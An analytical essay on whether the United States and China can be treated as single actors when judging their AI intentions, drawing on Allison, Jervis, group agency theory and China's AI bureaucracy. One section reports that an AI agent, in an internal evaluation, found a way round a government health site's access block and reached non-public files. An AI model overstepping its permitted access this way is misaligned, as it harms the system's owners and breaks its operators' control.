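# Treating China or the United States as a unitary actor in judging AI intentions

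## Background: speaking of a country as if it had one mind

The unitary actor assumption is the simplification that a state has one set of beliefs and aims and acts on them as a person would. Diplomats, journalists and scholars use it when they write that China wants one thing or that the United States fears another. Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence rely heavily on it, because so much depends on what the two leading AI powers would do with the technology, and outsiders can rarely observe how either government makes decisions.

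In one week of November 2026, it was hard to say whether "the United States" intended to work with China on AI or to hold it back. On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced American AI chips. On Thursday 19 November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, by the Chinese government's account, pledged greater cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that Trump was sitting next to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new curbs.

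A country may hold both aims without contradiction, just as one person can want a rival to have fewer chips and also want that rival to call when an AI system escapes human control. Bessent argued roughly this on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that keeping humans in charge of military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he urged American laboratories to keep their lead. But the pledge and the rule may also have come from different people with different reasons, and perhaps nobody ever weighed one against the other. These two explanations look the same from outside, but they lead to very different expectations about what comes next.

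### What the assumption claims

When reporters asked Rubio about AI safeguards on 10 November, he spoke of each country as if it had one mind. He said the "Chinese system" will always look after its own interest, just as America does (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). This claim is very hard to disprove, however realistic it sounds, because Rubio did not specify what the interest is or who gets to judge it. American officials have defended both banning and selling chips, and either can be presented as the national interest.

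Treating a country as a unitary actor assumes three things, each of which can fail separately. The first is that the state ranks its aims consistently, so that one office does not put safety ahead of speed while another does the reverse. The second is that the people acting for the state work from roughly the same picture of the facts. The third is that licensing offices, military units and companies carry out what the leadership decides, which can fail badly even when the government's aims are consistent.

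### Intentions, capabilities and stated aims

The American political scientist Jervis (1968) defined a state's intentions as the ways it expects to act "in a wide range of future contingencies" in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a research note on how governments misjudge one another. On this definition, an intention is a long list of conditionals. The American government's list would include what it would do if a Chinese laboratory took the lead in AI, or if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Jervis added that most entries on such a list are not worked-out plans, and that a nation or a person may not know how they will act.

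Jervis wrote of how the state "feels" it will act, as if it had one mind, although a page later he faulted other theorists for ignoring the fact that "states are not individuals". His definition is usable without the word "feels". A state's intention is then how it would act across a range of future circumstances, though this leaves open who does the acting.

Capabilities are separate from intentions. They are what a state could do if the people running it chose to. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 percent of China's domestic AI server market this year. That estimate is evidence of how much computing Chinese firms could do without American hardware, but not of what Xi, a general or a company founder would do with the resulting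 models. Capabilities and intentions do interact, though. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this belief complicates any talks about cooperation.

Stated aims are what officials announce, and one official can announce several that conflict. In Shenzhen Trump opposed any global regulation that might "stifle" the technology and, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, also told his audience that "we have to watch it". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) A listener could infer either a permissive or a cautious American policy from that speech. Observers would therefore have to interpret a state's aims even if one person really did decide them all.

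The incident channel illustrates the distinction between a stated aim, a capability and an intention. In September 2026 the two governments stated an aim when they agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They may not yet have the capability to act on it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing a report on. The question of intention is whether anyone in Washington or Beijing would actually use the line during an embarrassing accident once that system was in place.

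### Allison's three models

The standard alternatives to the one-mind picture come from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, who set them out in a 1969 article, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and expanded them in the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. For thirteen days in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Allison explained this crisis in three ways, each based on a different idea of what a government is.

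The rational actor model treats a government as a single decision-maker that works out the consequences of its options and picks the one that best serves its goals. To explain why the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba, an analyst looks for an aim that would make the decision sensible, such as defending Cuba or catching up cheaply in the nuclear balance. The model adds a theory of choice to the unitary actor assumption, and Allison thought most analysts used the model without noticing.

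The organisational process model starts from the fact that large organisations carry out a government's actions by following routines. Leaders can trigger a routine or choose between two of them, but they can seldom invent a new one quickly. Allison used the model to explain why the Soviet government shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the crews in Cuba then built the sites in the layout they used in the Soviet Union and left them without camouflage, which helped American analysts recognise them in aerial photographs. This combination makes little sense as the strategy of a single careful planner, but it could result from an organisation following its routines.

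In the governmental politics model, a decision is the outcome of bargaining among officials who hold different jobs, see different dangers and have unequal power. Allison cited the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' views depend on the positions they hold. The result may be something that none of them proposed. On this reading, the American naval blockade of Cuba came out of days of argument among President Kennedy's advisers, some of whom wanted air strikes, and the way coalitions formed mattered as much as the merits of the options.

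The models can all be partly right about the same event. Analysts who use different models look for different things, and so form different expectations.

### One export rule, read three ways

The rule of 16 November is a fair test case. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries and restricts foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms.

An observer using the rational actor model asks what goal the rule serves. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as calibrated to tighten weak controls without antagonising China too much on the eve of a summit. That fits US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer's statement in September that the American side had taken export controls touching national security "off the table" in trade talks. Together, these suggest a government that treats chips as a security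 matter, won't trade them for concessions, and handles cooperation on accidents separately. The observer would then expect the government to tighten controls wherever chips leak through, but never enough to break the trade truce. He would also expect it to retreat if Chinese retaliation did enough damage, as GZERO Media thinks it did in 2025, when Trump backed down in the trade war.

China's Commerce Ministry, at least in public, treats American agencies with different legal powers as a single actor. *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*, an article by 蕭 for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, reports that on 1 December the ministry's spokesperson described the limits on remote computing as an attempt to hold down Chinese AI. The same statement listed sanctions on Chinese companies alongside more than 20 measures by the Federal Communications Commission, a telecommunications regulator separate from the Commerce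 Department.

The organisational reading begins with what the export control office did last time. The Biden administration introduced the main chip restrictions in October 2022, and the Trump administration has kept them largely intact, according to The Korea Times. The office uses licences, lists of countries and technical thresholds to close the gaps that companies find, such as renting chips abroad when they can't import them. An observer who thinks like this expects another rule of the same kind, perhaps with more countries on the list, followed by slow licensing and disputes over definitions. He would not expect a warm summit in Shenzhen to change much, because it would not give licensing officers new instructions. He would also be reluctant to treat the date of the rule as a message, since it may only be the date on which the paperwork was finished.

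The governmental politics reading treats policy as the result of a contest among officials. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but on 20 November he played them down, insisting that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". When reporters asked Trump about the divisions on the day of the rule, he replied that you would not want to "insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an aggregator's copy of a news report. GZERO Media, which also talks of calibration, thinks that a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia strengthened the officials and legislators who want a harder line, and it expects Congress to attach further controls to the annual defence bill in December. An observer who takes this reading watches appointments, hearings and votes, and expects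 policy to change abruptly when one side gains ground. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, assumed such divisions when she advised Chinese negotiators through NDTV to work "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team.

Jervis compares this problem to looking at balls with one eye. A golf ball close by, a baseball further off and a basketball further still can all form the same image on the retina, so the observer needs another clue to tell them apart. For the chip rule, a useful clue would be the American response to a real Chinese concession, such as a freer supply of rare earths. If the United States acts as a single decision-maker, it should give something of similar value in return. If routine determines the response, the licensing office should carry on unchanged for months. If internal bargaining determines it, the concession should help the officials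 who argued for it, and might provoke their opponents in Congress into tightening the controls by law.

Politics seems to best explain the timing in November. According to GZERO Media, Trump had known about the Nvidia affair behind the scandal since the previous autumn and had chosen not to act; then the public found out. Routine seems to better explain the form of the rule. The pairing of the rule with the pledge made the week puzzling, but it isn't evidence of division on its own, because a single decision-maker with two aims could have produced both.

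### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The governments have met on AI several times, and what they have agreed is fairly thin.

- Geneva, May 2024. American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI, under President Joe Biden. They exchanged views and announced no agreement. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, lists six Chinese bodies at the table, led by the foreign ministry, and on the American side the National Security Council and the State and Commerce Departments.
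- November 2024. Biden and Xi agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, a precedent that Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, recalls in its account of the Shenzhen meeting.
- Beijing, May 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the two sides announced that they would start a government dialogue on AI.
- New York, 20 September 2026. Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Vice Premier He Lifeng. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that the Chinese government had not said whether it accepted. China's Commerce Ministry described the round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
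- Washington, late September 2026. At Trump and Xi's second summit of the year the governments agreed to set up the incident channel and to continue the talks, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese side an AI dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) adds that they set the next round for November.
- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's account has both countries preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control. Bessent reported a further understanding, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. No written statement released after the talks contains it, as VOA pointed out.

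Throughout the talks, officials have planned more than the two sides have agreed. Bessent said in a speech on 11 November that he hoped to use the Shenzhen trip to build the incident channel and to compare practices for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). A day earlier, Rubio had described the talks as "still a work in progress", with nothing to announce. According to people familiar with the discussions cited in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, the channel was not yet working in mid-November, and senior officials were relying on direct contact with one another. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round.

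Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported that on 30 November the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the trade representative's office jointly warned American companies about new Chinese regulations. The warning contained no new sanctions, but it is a second case of such timing, which makes the timing of the November chip rule harder to attribute to chance.

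## Whose intentions count as the state's

Jervis's definition of a state's intention leaves open who is acting, and an observer who gets this wrong will study the wrong people. The obvious candidate is the leader. Another answer combines the views of everyone who takes part in the decision. Some philosophers think a well-organised government is an agent in its own right, with intentions that few of its members may share. One school of political scientists doubts that a group of many people can intend anything.

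### The leader's intention

On the simplest account, "the United States intends to cooperate on AI" means that the president does. Much supports this account. A president or a general secretary can overrule ministers and dismiss them, and foreign negotiators know whom they have to persuade. The account may even be completely right for a few decisions. If two leaders settle something between themselves at a summit, their own aims probably explain the result better than anything their ministries wrote beforehand.

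But leaders have no view about most of the contingencies on Jervis's list. Suppose an alert comes through the incident channel at night, and the official on duty has to decide whether it is serious enough to wake anyone. The country's response depends on that official and on instructions the leader has probably never read. If only the leader's intentions count, the country has no intention about false alarms, even though its behaviour during one might be quite predictable.

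Leaders also know only part of what their governments know. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, gives the example of modern war, which involves so many specialised tasks that nobody understands all of them. He draws on research into how groups think, including Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship, where the crew together produce knowledge that none of them could produce alone.

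Turnover is another complication. Biden left office two months after he and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, but most of the officers and civil servants who handle those weapons stayed in their jobs, and most of their procedures stayed in place. An American intention therefore seems not to belong to the president alone. If it did, this one would have lapsed on the day Biden left, and Chinese officials would have had no reason to give it any weight until Trump took a position of his own.

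A defender of the leader account could reply that a leader intends whatever he permits. This covers conduct he knows about and tolerates, but not conduct he has never heard of, which probably includes a good deal of AI work.

### A sum of the members' views

If the leader's intentions are not enough, perhaps more people's intentions should count. Wendt attributes the most sophisticated version of this idea to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who does not posit a group mind over and above the members. Bratman holds that a group intends something when its members personally share the intention and this is common knowledge among them, so that each believes the others share it, believes that the others believe this, and so on.

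Wendt collects five objections:

- The account is circular, because anyone who wants to add up the citizens' intentions must already know which state they are citizens of.
- A group can intend something that none of its members intends, since people carry out policies from duty, from fear or because the rules require it.
- A group's intention can outlast a complete change of members.
- No individual can perform acts such as war or sanctions.
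- People can intend only what they control, and no individual controls a group.

The last two objections look weak when the individual is a head of government. A president can intend a war without fighting in it, much as someone who hires builders can intend to have a house without laying a brick. The objection that groups can intend what their members don't is much stronger.

Three ministries in a hypothetical country must decide whether to back an AI agreement. They all accept that the country should sign only if inspectors could verify the agreement and the rival would comply with it, but they disagree about whether these conditions are met.

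| Ministry | Could inspectors verify it? | Would the rival comply? | Back the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defence ministry | Yes | No | No |
| Science ministry | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three ministries would support the agreement only if inspectors could verify it and the rival would comply. Two think inspectors could verify it and two think the rival would comply, but only one believes both, so the other two reject the agreement. A foreign analyst who knew what every ministry thinks still couldn't say whether the country intends to sign, because that depends on how the ministries vote. The country refuses if they vote on the agreement itself, but signs if they vote on each condition separately, since each condition wins a majority.

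The puzzle comes from law, where it is called the doctrinal paradox. On a panel of three judges, a majority may find that a valid contract existed and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, even though a majority would rule for the defendant. The philosopher Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the discursive dilemma.

A group's position can differ even more from its members' views. Suppose the invented case had a third condition, that the agreement must preserve the country's lead, and each ministry doubted a different one of the three. Every condition would pass by two votes to one, but all three ministries would oppose the agreement. A government that followed its votes on the conditions would sign it anyway.

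### A group agent with a settled procedure

Pettit concludes that groups that avow purposes will keep running into this dilemma, and that they must resolve it by keeping the group's own judgments consistent, even when that means overriding what most members think about a particular question. He argues that groups that do this are intentional subjects in their own right. Christian List and Pettit developed the idea in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Roughly, a group is an agent if it has a settled way of forming beliefs and aims that are consistent enough to act on, and it acts on them.

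A government has a practical reason to want this consistency. If it announces in March that inspectors could verify an agreement and in May that the rival would comply, then refuses the agreement in June because the conditions don't hold, other governments will soon stop listening to its announcements.

Wendt reaches a similar view with a different argument. He distinguishes loose groups that pursue a shared goal without a central authority, such as a poetry reading group, from corporate groups, whose central authority can impose binding decisions on members. He counts states as corporate groups and thinks their intentions are real, not just a convenient way of talking. His main evidence is that scholars who treat states as persons explain a great deal of world politics, which would be a miracle if the idea referred to nothing. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion that something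 is an intentional system if assuming it has beliefs and aims makes its behaviour "reliably and voluminously predictable".

Dennett's criterion is useful here because governments can fail it. The Soviet government arguably failed it when it left its missile sites in Cuba uncamouflaged. The United States and China have held only a handful of official meetings on AI since 2024, which is too short a record to call voluminous. Both governments may turn out to be predictable in this way, but so far the evidence has to come from other subjects.

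The invented ministries also raise a problem for one version of Wendt's argument, which says that two states whose members had identical intentions would themselves have identical intentions. The three ministries, with the same opinions, would sign under one voting procedure and refuse under the other, so the state's intention must depend partly on the procedure. Wendt can probably accept this, since he speaks elsewhere of the "structured interaction" of individuals. But it means an observer needs to know how the ministries combine their answers as well as what each one thinks.

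Members can also game a procedure. Suppose the ministries vote on the two conditions. The defence ministry opposes the agreement because it thinks the rival would cheat, but it sees that both conditions will pass. So it claims to doubt the inspections as well. Verification now fails by two votes to one, and the agreement is rejected. The official finding is that inspectors could not verify the agreement, although two of the three ministries privately believe they could. Foreign diplomats who took this finding as the state's belief might spend years designing better inspections, when the real obstacle was distrust of the rival.

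The group agent account therefore works best where a government has a procedure, follows it, and gets fairly honest reports from the people who contribute to it. An export licensing office might meet that standard on an ordinary day, but a cabinet fighting over whether to race to develop AI probably won't.

### The sceptic's objection

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle thinks it is a mistake to look for a legislature's intention. In his 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, he calls legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". He had not softened much when he and Miriam Jorgensen later wrote *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, which opens with a mock dictionary entry that defines a legislature as "a body with no head and 535 bellies", one for each member of Congress.

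His reason is that majorities can contradict one another even when every member has a clear ranking of the options. For example, the same three ministries might have to choose among an agreement with the rival, voluntary restraint without one, and racing.

| Ministry | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Agreement | Restraint | Racing |
| Science ministry | Restraint | Racing | Agreement |
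| Defence ministry | Racing | Agreement | Restraint |

Each of these rankings is understandable. The science ministry would rather race than sign because it strongly dislikes having foreign inspectors in its laboratories. The defence ministry wants to race, but if the country must hold back, it wants the rival bound as well.

Each pairwise comparison of the options produces a two-to-one majority. The foreign and defence ministries prefer agreement to restraint, the foreign and science ministries prefer restraint to racing, and the science and defence ministries prefer racing to agreement. These majorities form a cycle, so no option beats both of the others.

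The outcome then depends on who sets the agenda. Suppose that the ministries vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. Agreement beats restraint, restraint beats racing, and racing beats agreement, so whichever option is held for the second vote wins. An official who controls the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three policies. If someone else takes over that job, the country may switch from racing to agreement even though nobody in it has changed their mind, and from abroad this would look like a change of intentions.

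One reply is that such circles are rare, because real legislatures have committees, party discipline and rules that keep many options from being put to a vote against each other. A mathematical version of this reply places the options on a line from most to least cooperative (agreement, restraint, racing). If every ministry likes an option less the further it lies from that ministry's favourite, majority preferences can't form a circle. The defence ministry breaks this condition because it prefers both ends of the line to the middle. If it ranked restraint above agreement instead, restraint would beat each of the other options, whatever the order of voting. But a military that preferred mutual limits to one-sided restraint would not be unusual, so the reply is less reassuring about AI agreements than it might be about the level of a tax.

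A different reply accepts that Congress has no intention but disputes the reason. In *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, Doerfler (2017) argues that this is because Congress lacks the structure of delegation that lets a corporation's officers act for the whole, not because members' intentions are hard to add up. If Doerfler is right, scepticism about Congress doesn't carry over to an executive branch, which consists largely of people acting under delegated authority. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, go further and argue that even the legislature is an agent, with a "rational point of view" that its procedures and structures help to shape.

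The sceptic seems right about any decision where nobody has the final say. A president with a clear ranking of the options breaks the circle of majority preferences, because he doesn't have to hold a vote. If he has no clear ranking and goes along with whatever most of the people in the room prefer, the circle returns, and whoever arranged the meeting regains power over the outcome.

### Four powers, one act at a time

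So each account fits some decisions and fails on others, and choosing one for a whole country makes little sense. It is more practical to take one act at a time and identify who holds each of four powers over it.

A person can have power over what a state does by making a decision and getting others to carry it out, by acting before anyone senior has approved, by stopping or stalling an act, or by supplying the facts that shape what deciders believe. The test for whether someone holds one of these powers is whether the act would change if his aims were reversed. If a famous scientist's coming to support AI safety would change nothing about a training run, his speeches are poor evidence of what the country will do about that run.

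The table shows how the test applies in general terms to leaders, militaries, security services, frontier firms (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level) and scientists. The holders differ from country to country.

| Act | Decide | Act without orders | Block | Shape beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Firms' executives; leaders where the state directs the firm | Scientists within the firm, on a small scale | Leaders, through law, chips or electricity | Scientists on risk; security services on the rival's progress |
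| Fielding a military system | Leaders for major systems; military chiefs for ordinary ones | Commanders who stretch an approved use | Leaders; firms that refuse to supply | Military testers; firms with a product to sell |
| A cyber intrusion | Leaders, or heads of security services and militaries | Operators and contractors; a firm that loses control of its AI agent | Leaders, if they hear of it in time | Security services, who report on their own work |
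| Selling chips | Firms, within limits that leaders set | Resellers who evade the limits | Leaders, through licences; the buyer's government | Firms on lost sales; security services on military use |
| Signing an agreement | Leaders | Almost nobody | Legislatures; militaries, security services or firms that refuse inspection | Scientists on verification; security services on compliance |

A government's main power over the training of a frontier model is often the power to block it, and observers easily misread why a government has not done so. Officials may let a large training run go ahead because they approve of it, because they have no legal means of stopping it, or because they do not know it is happening. These cases look alike from outside, and a rival could learn about the government's aims for AI only from the first.

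Who decides on a military system depends on its size. A head of government may personally approve an autonomous weapon but never hear about a planning tool that changes how quickly officers choose targets. Commanders have some room to improvise with either, and foreign governments have at times suspected Chinese military units of doing things that China's leaders had not ordered.

A cyber intrusion is the hardest of the five to interpret. A security service may propose the operation, carry it out and then tell the leader what it achieved, so it holds part of almost every power. The victim sees the intrusion and perhaps evidence linking it to a country. That is fair evidence of what someone there could do, but much weaker evidence of what the leader wanted.

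A firm that wants to sell chips and the official who can refuse it a licence often disagree, so a sale shows only that the seller wanted it and that nobody stopped it. If a reseller routes the chips through a third country, the sale doesn't even show that the government had a chance to object.

Signing an agreement comes closest to the picture of a state as a single mind, because only a leader or someone acting for him can do it, and it is a deliberate act. Even here the leader depends on others. In the first invented example, scientists would normally assess the condition about verification, and the security services would assess the one about compliance. Someone who wanted to predict whether the leader would sign would need to know what those experts were telling him.

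Evidence about one act is therefore a poor guide to another. A signature is good evidence about a leader but weak evidence about what engineers will do next spring. An observer can learn about a firm's ambitions from a training run, but needs more evidence to attribute them to the state. The test's weak point is that outsiders often can't see the powers. They can look up who signs a licence, but they usually have to guess whose briefing the leader reads first.

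### How observers assign reputations

Political scientists have run experiments on a related question, whether observers attribute a country's behaviour to the country or to its leader. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) coded 42 prominent works on reputation in their field and found that 69 percent treated the country as the bearer of the reputation, while 21 percent treated the leader as the bearer. Their theory is that a reputation should attach most to whoever has the most influence over the decision, which could vary by subject within one country. They suggest, for example, that leaders of democracies have more influence over national security than over monetary policy, so a leader's past should be a better guide to security decisions.

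Renshon and colleagues tested the theory with two survey experiments. For the first, in August 2014, they recruited 1,804 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B and estimated how likely A was to back down. They randomly varied four facts: whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two crises with B, whether those crises happened under A's current leader or the previous one, whether the leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and which country was stronger.

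Respondents put the chance that A would stand firm at 35 percent if it had backed down before and at 80 percent if it had stood firm, a difference of 45 percentage points. The difference was still 35 points when a different leader had been in charge, and the authors treat this as the country's own reputation. They count the increase in the effect when the same leader was still in office as the leader's reputation. That increase was 16 points for leaders with very little control and 24 for leaders with complete control. The 8-point gap between those figures, with a margin of 6 either way, is the evidence for their theory.

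The second experiment, in February 2015, had a larger sample of 3,177 and replaced the abstract countries with a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, based on a war game. A record of standing firm raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm again from 32 to 66 percent. The leader's reputation added 5 points when he had little influence and 11 when he had a lot. The accepted manuscript puts the effect of the country's reputation at 38 points, but this can't be right, because the effect averaged 34 points overall and was smaller under a different leader. The regression results in the appendix imply about 30.

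Both experiments therefore support the claim that people pay more attention to a leader's record when the leader has more influence. The effect is modest compared with that of the country's reputation, though, and one result from the first experiment suggests how strong the habit of personifying countries may be. Some respondents read that A's leader had complete control of foreign policy and that a different leader had been in power during the earlier crises. They still raised their estimate by 28 points if A had stood firm in those crises. In the simplest version of the paper's mathematical model, where each new leader's character is independent of the last, A's earlier behavior should not have changed their estimate at all. The respondents may have been treating A as a single person with a stable character. They may also have reasonably assumed that one country tends to produce similar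 leaders, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Survey responses can show how members of the public reason about a dispute when given the relevant facts in a few sentences, but not how governments decide. A Chinese analyst trying to work out who controls American AI policy has no experts to tell him that the president's influence is "complete". Renshon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory applies only where observers can judge a decision-maker's influence precisely enough. They expect officials to show the pattern more strongly than the public, because officials know more and have more to lose from a mistake. But they didn't test officials, and they concede that expert knowledge might instead lead officials to rely less on reputation. The experiments also concerned resolve in a military crisis, so it is a guess that people would reason the same way about a promise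 to limit AI.

### When nobody ordered the act

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to the American firm OpenAI got into non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. According to Dünya's Turkish report *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*, the agent was looking for information on health spending during an internal OpenAI evaluation, and when the site blocked access to some of the material, it found a way round. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

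OpenAI, an American firm, built and ran the agent that broke into an Australian government system. Neither the Australian government's account nor OpenAI's mentions an order from an American official, and OpenAI denies that it wanted the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the firm's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend". Under the four-power test, the firm had the power to decide on the evaluation, and the agent's internet access let it do something that nobody had decided on. American officials could perhaps have blocked such evaluations by law, so the episode is evidence about what American rules allowed in June 2026, but hardly any evidence about American aims towards Australia.

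Responsibility does not require intention. OpenAI chose to run an agent that could reach other people's systems, so it is responsible for what the agent did there. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about both the breach and the delay in reporting it. OpenAI did not notify the Australian agency that runs the site until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, and Dünya reports that it wrote to a public email address.

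Whether the United States is also legally responsible is a separate question. Under the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for private conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled, or that it later adopts as its own. It is also responsible for the conduct of its own soldiers and officials, even when they exceed their orders. So if a military unit had run the same agent against orders, the United States could have been responsible for an intrusion that its leaders did not intend. A state also has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights, as the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, but governments disagree about how far this duty applies to hacking.

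The Australian side of the story also fits poorly with treating a state as a single mind. The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, and Albanese said that investigators would look into why the government's own systems had missed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra. So even after OpenAI notified the government, it could matter a good deal which Australian official knew what, and on which day.

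How American officials respond to such an episode is better evidence of the state's intentions than the episode itself. They might require firms to report intrusions, punish careless testing, or let the firm carry on, and any of these responses would provide evidence on an item in Jervis's list that previously had none. Because Australia is an ally, it could safely treat the matter as a company's failure. If the site had belonged to a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing could reasonably have demanded an explanation from Washington, but the intrusion would have been weak evidence that the US government had been trying to gain access.

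## Who shapes China's AI conduct, and where they differ

China is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the government bodies that issue most rules. A decision about AI may begin in a party commission, go to a ministry for drafting and end with a city government or a company that has to carry it out. Outsiders can read the final rule and see which agencies signed it, but they rarely learn who argued for what. For that reason, Sheehan describes parts of his guide to this bureaucracy as informed speculation.

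### Who controls what

Xi leads both the party and the armed forces. He makes the party's main decisions with the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials, and its smaller Standing Committee. He can probably settle any AI question he takes up, but he seems to take up few. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, use his speeches as a guide to the general direction of policy and conclude that neither he nor the party seems to intervene directly in the details. They describe ministries that often choose their own policy tools without input from the Standing Committee. Outsiders can't easily verify this, because leaders sometimes give unpublished instructions.

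Party commissions connect individual leaders to particular ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is also the office of a commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The science ministry is likewise the office of a commission under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee. Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart in trade talks, runs the office of the party's economic commission. He also used to run the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which one of his protégés now runs. A dispute between two ministries could therefore also involve the leaders connected to them, but Sheehan says he doesn't know the overall effect of the NDRC's many ties to senior leaders.

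The table combines Sheehan's guide with Qiao-Franco and van Beek's account. The last column is partly an inference from what each group has done.

| Actor | Main power over AI | Apparent priority |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and the Politburo | Set the direction; overrule or dismiss anyone below | Technological strength without loss of party control |
| Party commissions | Approve major policies and pass leaders' wishes to ministries | Depends on the leader in charge |
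| CAC | Binding rules; registration and testing of models | Control of political content, and lately other AI risks |
| NDRC | Coordination of ministries; spreading AI through the economy | Growth, weighed against security |
| Science ministry | Research funding; advice to leaders on where AI is heading | Scientific progress and self-reliance |
| Industry ministry | Industrial standards and technical testing | Adoption by industry; lighter rules |
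| Commerce ministry | Export controls | Keeping key technology in China |
| Foreign ministry | AI diplomacy | A say in global rules; support from developing countries |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence; tests for cyber vulnerabilities | Secrets, both China's and other countries' |
| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Buying and using military AI | Military advantage |
| Frontier firms | Training and releasing models | Users, revenue, chips, foreign markets |
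| Leading scientists | Advice; drafts of standards and laws | Mixed; some press for action on catastrophic risks |
| Local governments | Subsidies, pilot projects, supervision of local firms | Investment, and credit with superiors |

The CAC has the most direct power over AI companies, which must register their models with it and pass its tests before release. For years its officials mainly checked whether a model would produce politically unacceptable content. Sheehan reports that over roughly the past two years they have also turned to cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. In 2025 two bodies under the CAC published a catalogue of AI risks that included loss of human control. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that a new version in September 2026 extends to agents and open-source models. Because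 the CAC handles both censorship and extreme risks, the existence of its tests is weak evidence of how seriously regulators take extreme risks. An observer would need to see what the tests contain.

The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, is much harder to observe. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required firms to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso described how those reports reach the security ministry. Its officers may want AI models that find software flaws and may not want every flaw fixed promptly, whereas officials responsible for the security of Chinese industry presumably would.

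Firms and scientists have no formal veto, but they supply much of the technical detail. Employees of Tencent, Xiaomi and the facial recognition company SenseTime have sat on the committee that writes China's information security standards. Local governments have more freedom to act than their formal position suggests. In 17 national pilot zones for AI, companies and research institutes may bypass some rules that would slow them down.

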